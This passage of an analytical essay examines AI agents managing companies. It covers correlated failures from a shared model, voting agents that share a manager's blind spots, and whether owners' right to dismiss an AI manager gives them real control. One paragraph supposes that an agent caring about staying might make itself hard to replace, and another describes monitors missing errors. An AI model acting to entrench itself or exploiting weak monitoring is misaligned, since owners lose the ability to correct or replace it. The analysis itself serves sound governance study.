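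Supplying AI to companies usually gives the developer less than control over them. Each company writes its own instructions and can switch to another supplier, and the developer may know nothing about their businesses. But a developer that wanted to influence its customers could reach thousands of companies at once, which no ordinary shareholder could do without buying a lot of shares.

A shared model also creates risk without anyone intending it. Suppose AI agents manage 1,000 companies, and each agent has a 1% chance per year of making a certain serious mistake. If the agents make mistakes independently, about ten companies are affected each year, usually between 4 and 16. If all the agents share one model and make the mistake together, no companies are affected in most years, but all 1,000 are affected in about one year in a hundred. The long-run average is the same, so an indicator built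 from company averages wouldn't distinguish the two cases. It should be reported alongside the share of company value that each developer's models manage.

The same model could also appear twice in one chain, for example if it ran both Cedar's manager and the agent that votes Birch's shares. Birch's vote is supposed to check Cedar's management. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI systems that monitor other agents may share those agents' blind spots. The voting agent could therefore miss a bad decision for the same reason the manager made it.

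The real cases so far differ in how much they depend on an outside developer. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Andon Labs has announced that it is opening its platform, so separately owned shops might one day share both a model and the software around it. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model that runs on the fund's own premises. If companies had to name the models that manage them or vote their shares, anyone could look for companies that depend on the same developer.

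### Is it enough to be able to dismiss the manager?

Owners could reasonably reply that they remain in control as long as they can dismiss the manager, even if they rarely do. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) explains that corporate law encourages owners to delegate because managers can then respond to events nobody planned for. Owners who constantly interfered would lose that benefit. A long period without a dismissal may mean that the owners are satisfied. AI agents are also easier to dismiss than people in some ways, since they have no notice period and employees are less likely to threaten to quit over their dismissal, as OpenAI's employees did over Sam Altman's.

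However, the value of this right depends on what the company would do next. Suppose Cedar's agent earns the company $10 million a year more than the best available human would. Shareholders who care about money will then put up with anything the agent does that costs them less than $10 million a year. If its advantage grows to $50 million, they will put up with five times as much, although their legal right to dismiss it hasn't changed. This is how the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would appear inside one company. (Ana would bear only 7.2% of the cost, or $720,000 of the first $10 million, so she might dismiss the agent when a sole owner wouldn't.)

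Owners also need a real alternative to the agent. Replacing Cedar's agent with another that runs on the same model might change very little. Going back to humans requires people who still know the business, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations check whether they could restore human decision-making. Delegation can erode the skills needed to do so. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites research in which an employer may prefer not to delegate to a more accurate AI system, because people who no longer make decisions have less reason to develop their judgement. Cedar might want to keep Greta for that reason, even if the agent makes slightly better decisions.

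The threat of dismissal may also work differently on an AI agent. Human managers usually want to keep their jobs, so they try to anticipate what the owners would object to. An agent that doesn't care whether it stays has no such incentive, so the owners would have to rely on instructing it and stepping in themselves. If an agent cares a great deal about staying, it might try to make itself hard to replace.

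The reply is therefore convincing for a company like Andon Labs, which could replace Luna tomorrow and lose very little, so its control doesn't depend on how often it intervenes. It is much less convincing for a company that can't operate for a week without its agent, whatever rights its shareholders have on paper. Cedar could find out which kind of company it is by letting a human team run the business for one week a year. If sales dip only a little, its owners can dismiss the agent without serious harm, but if orders stop going out, they will learn that they depend on the agent before they need to dismiss it.
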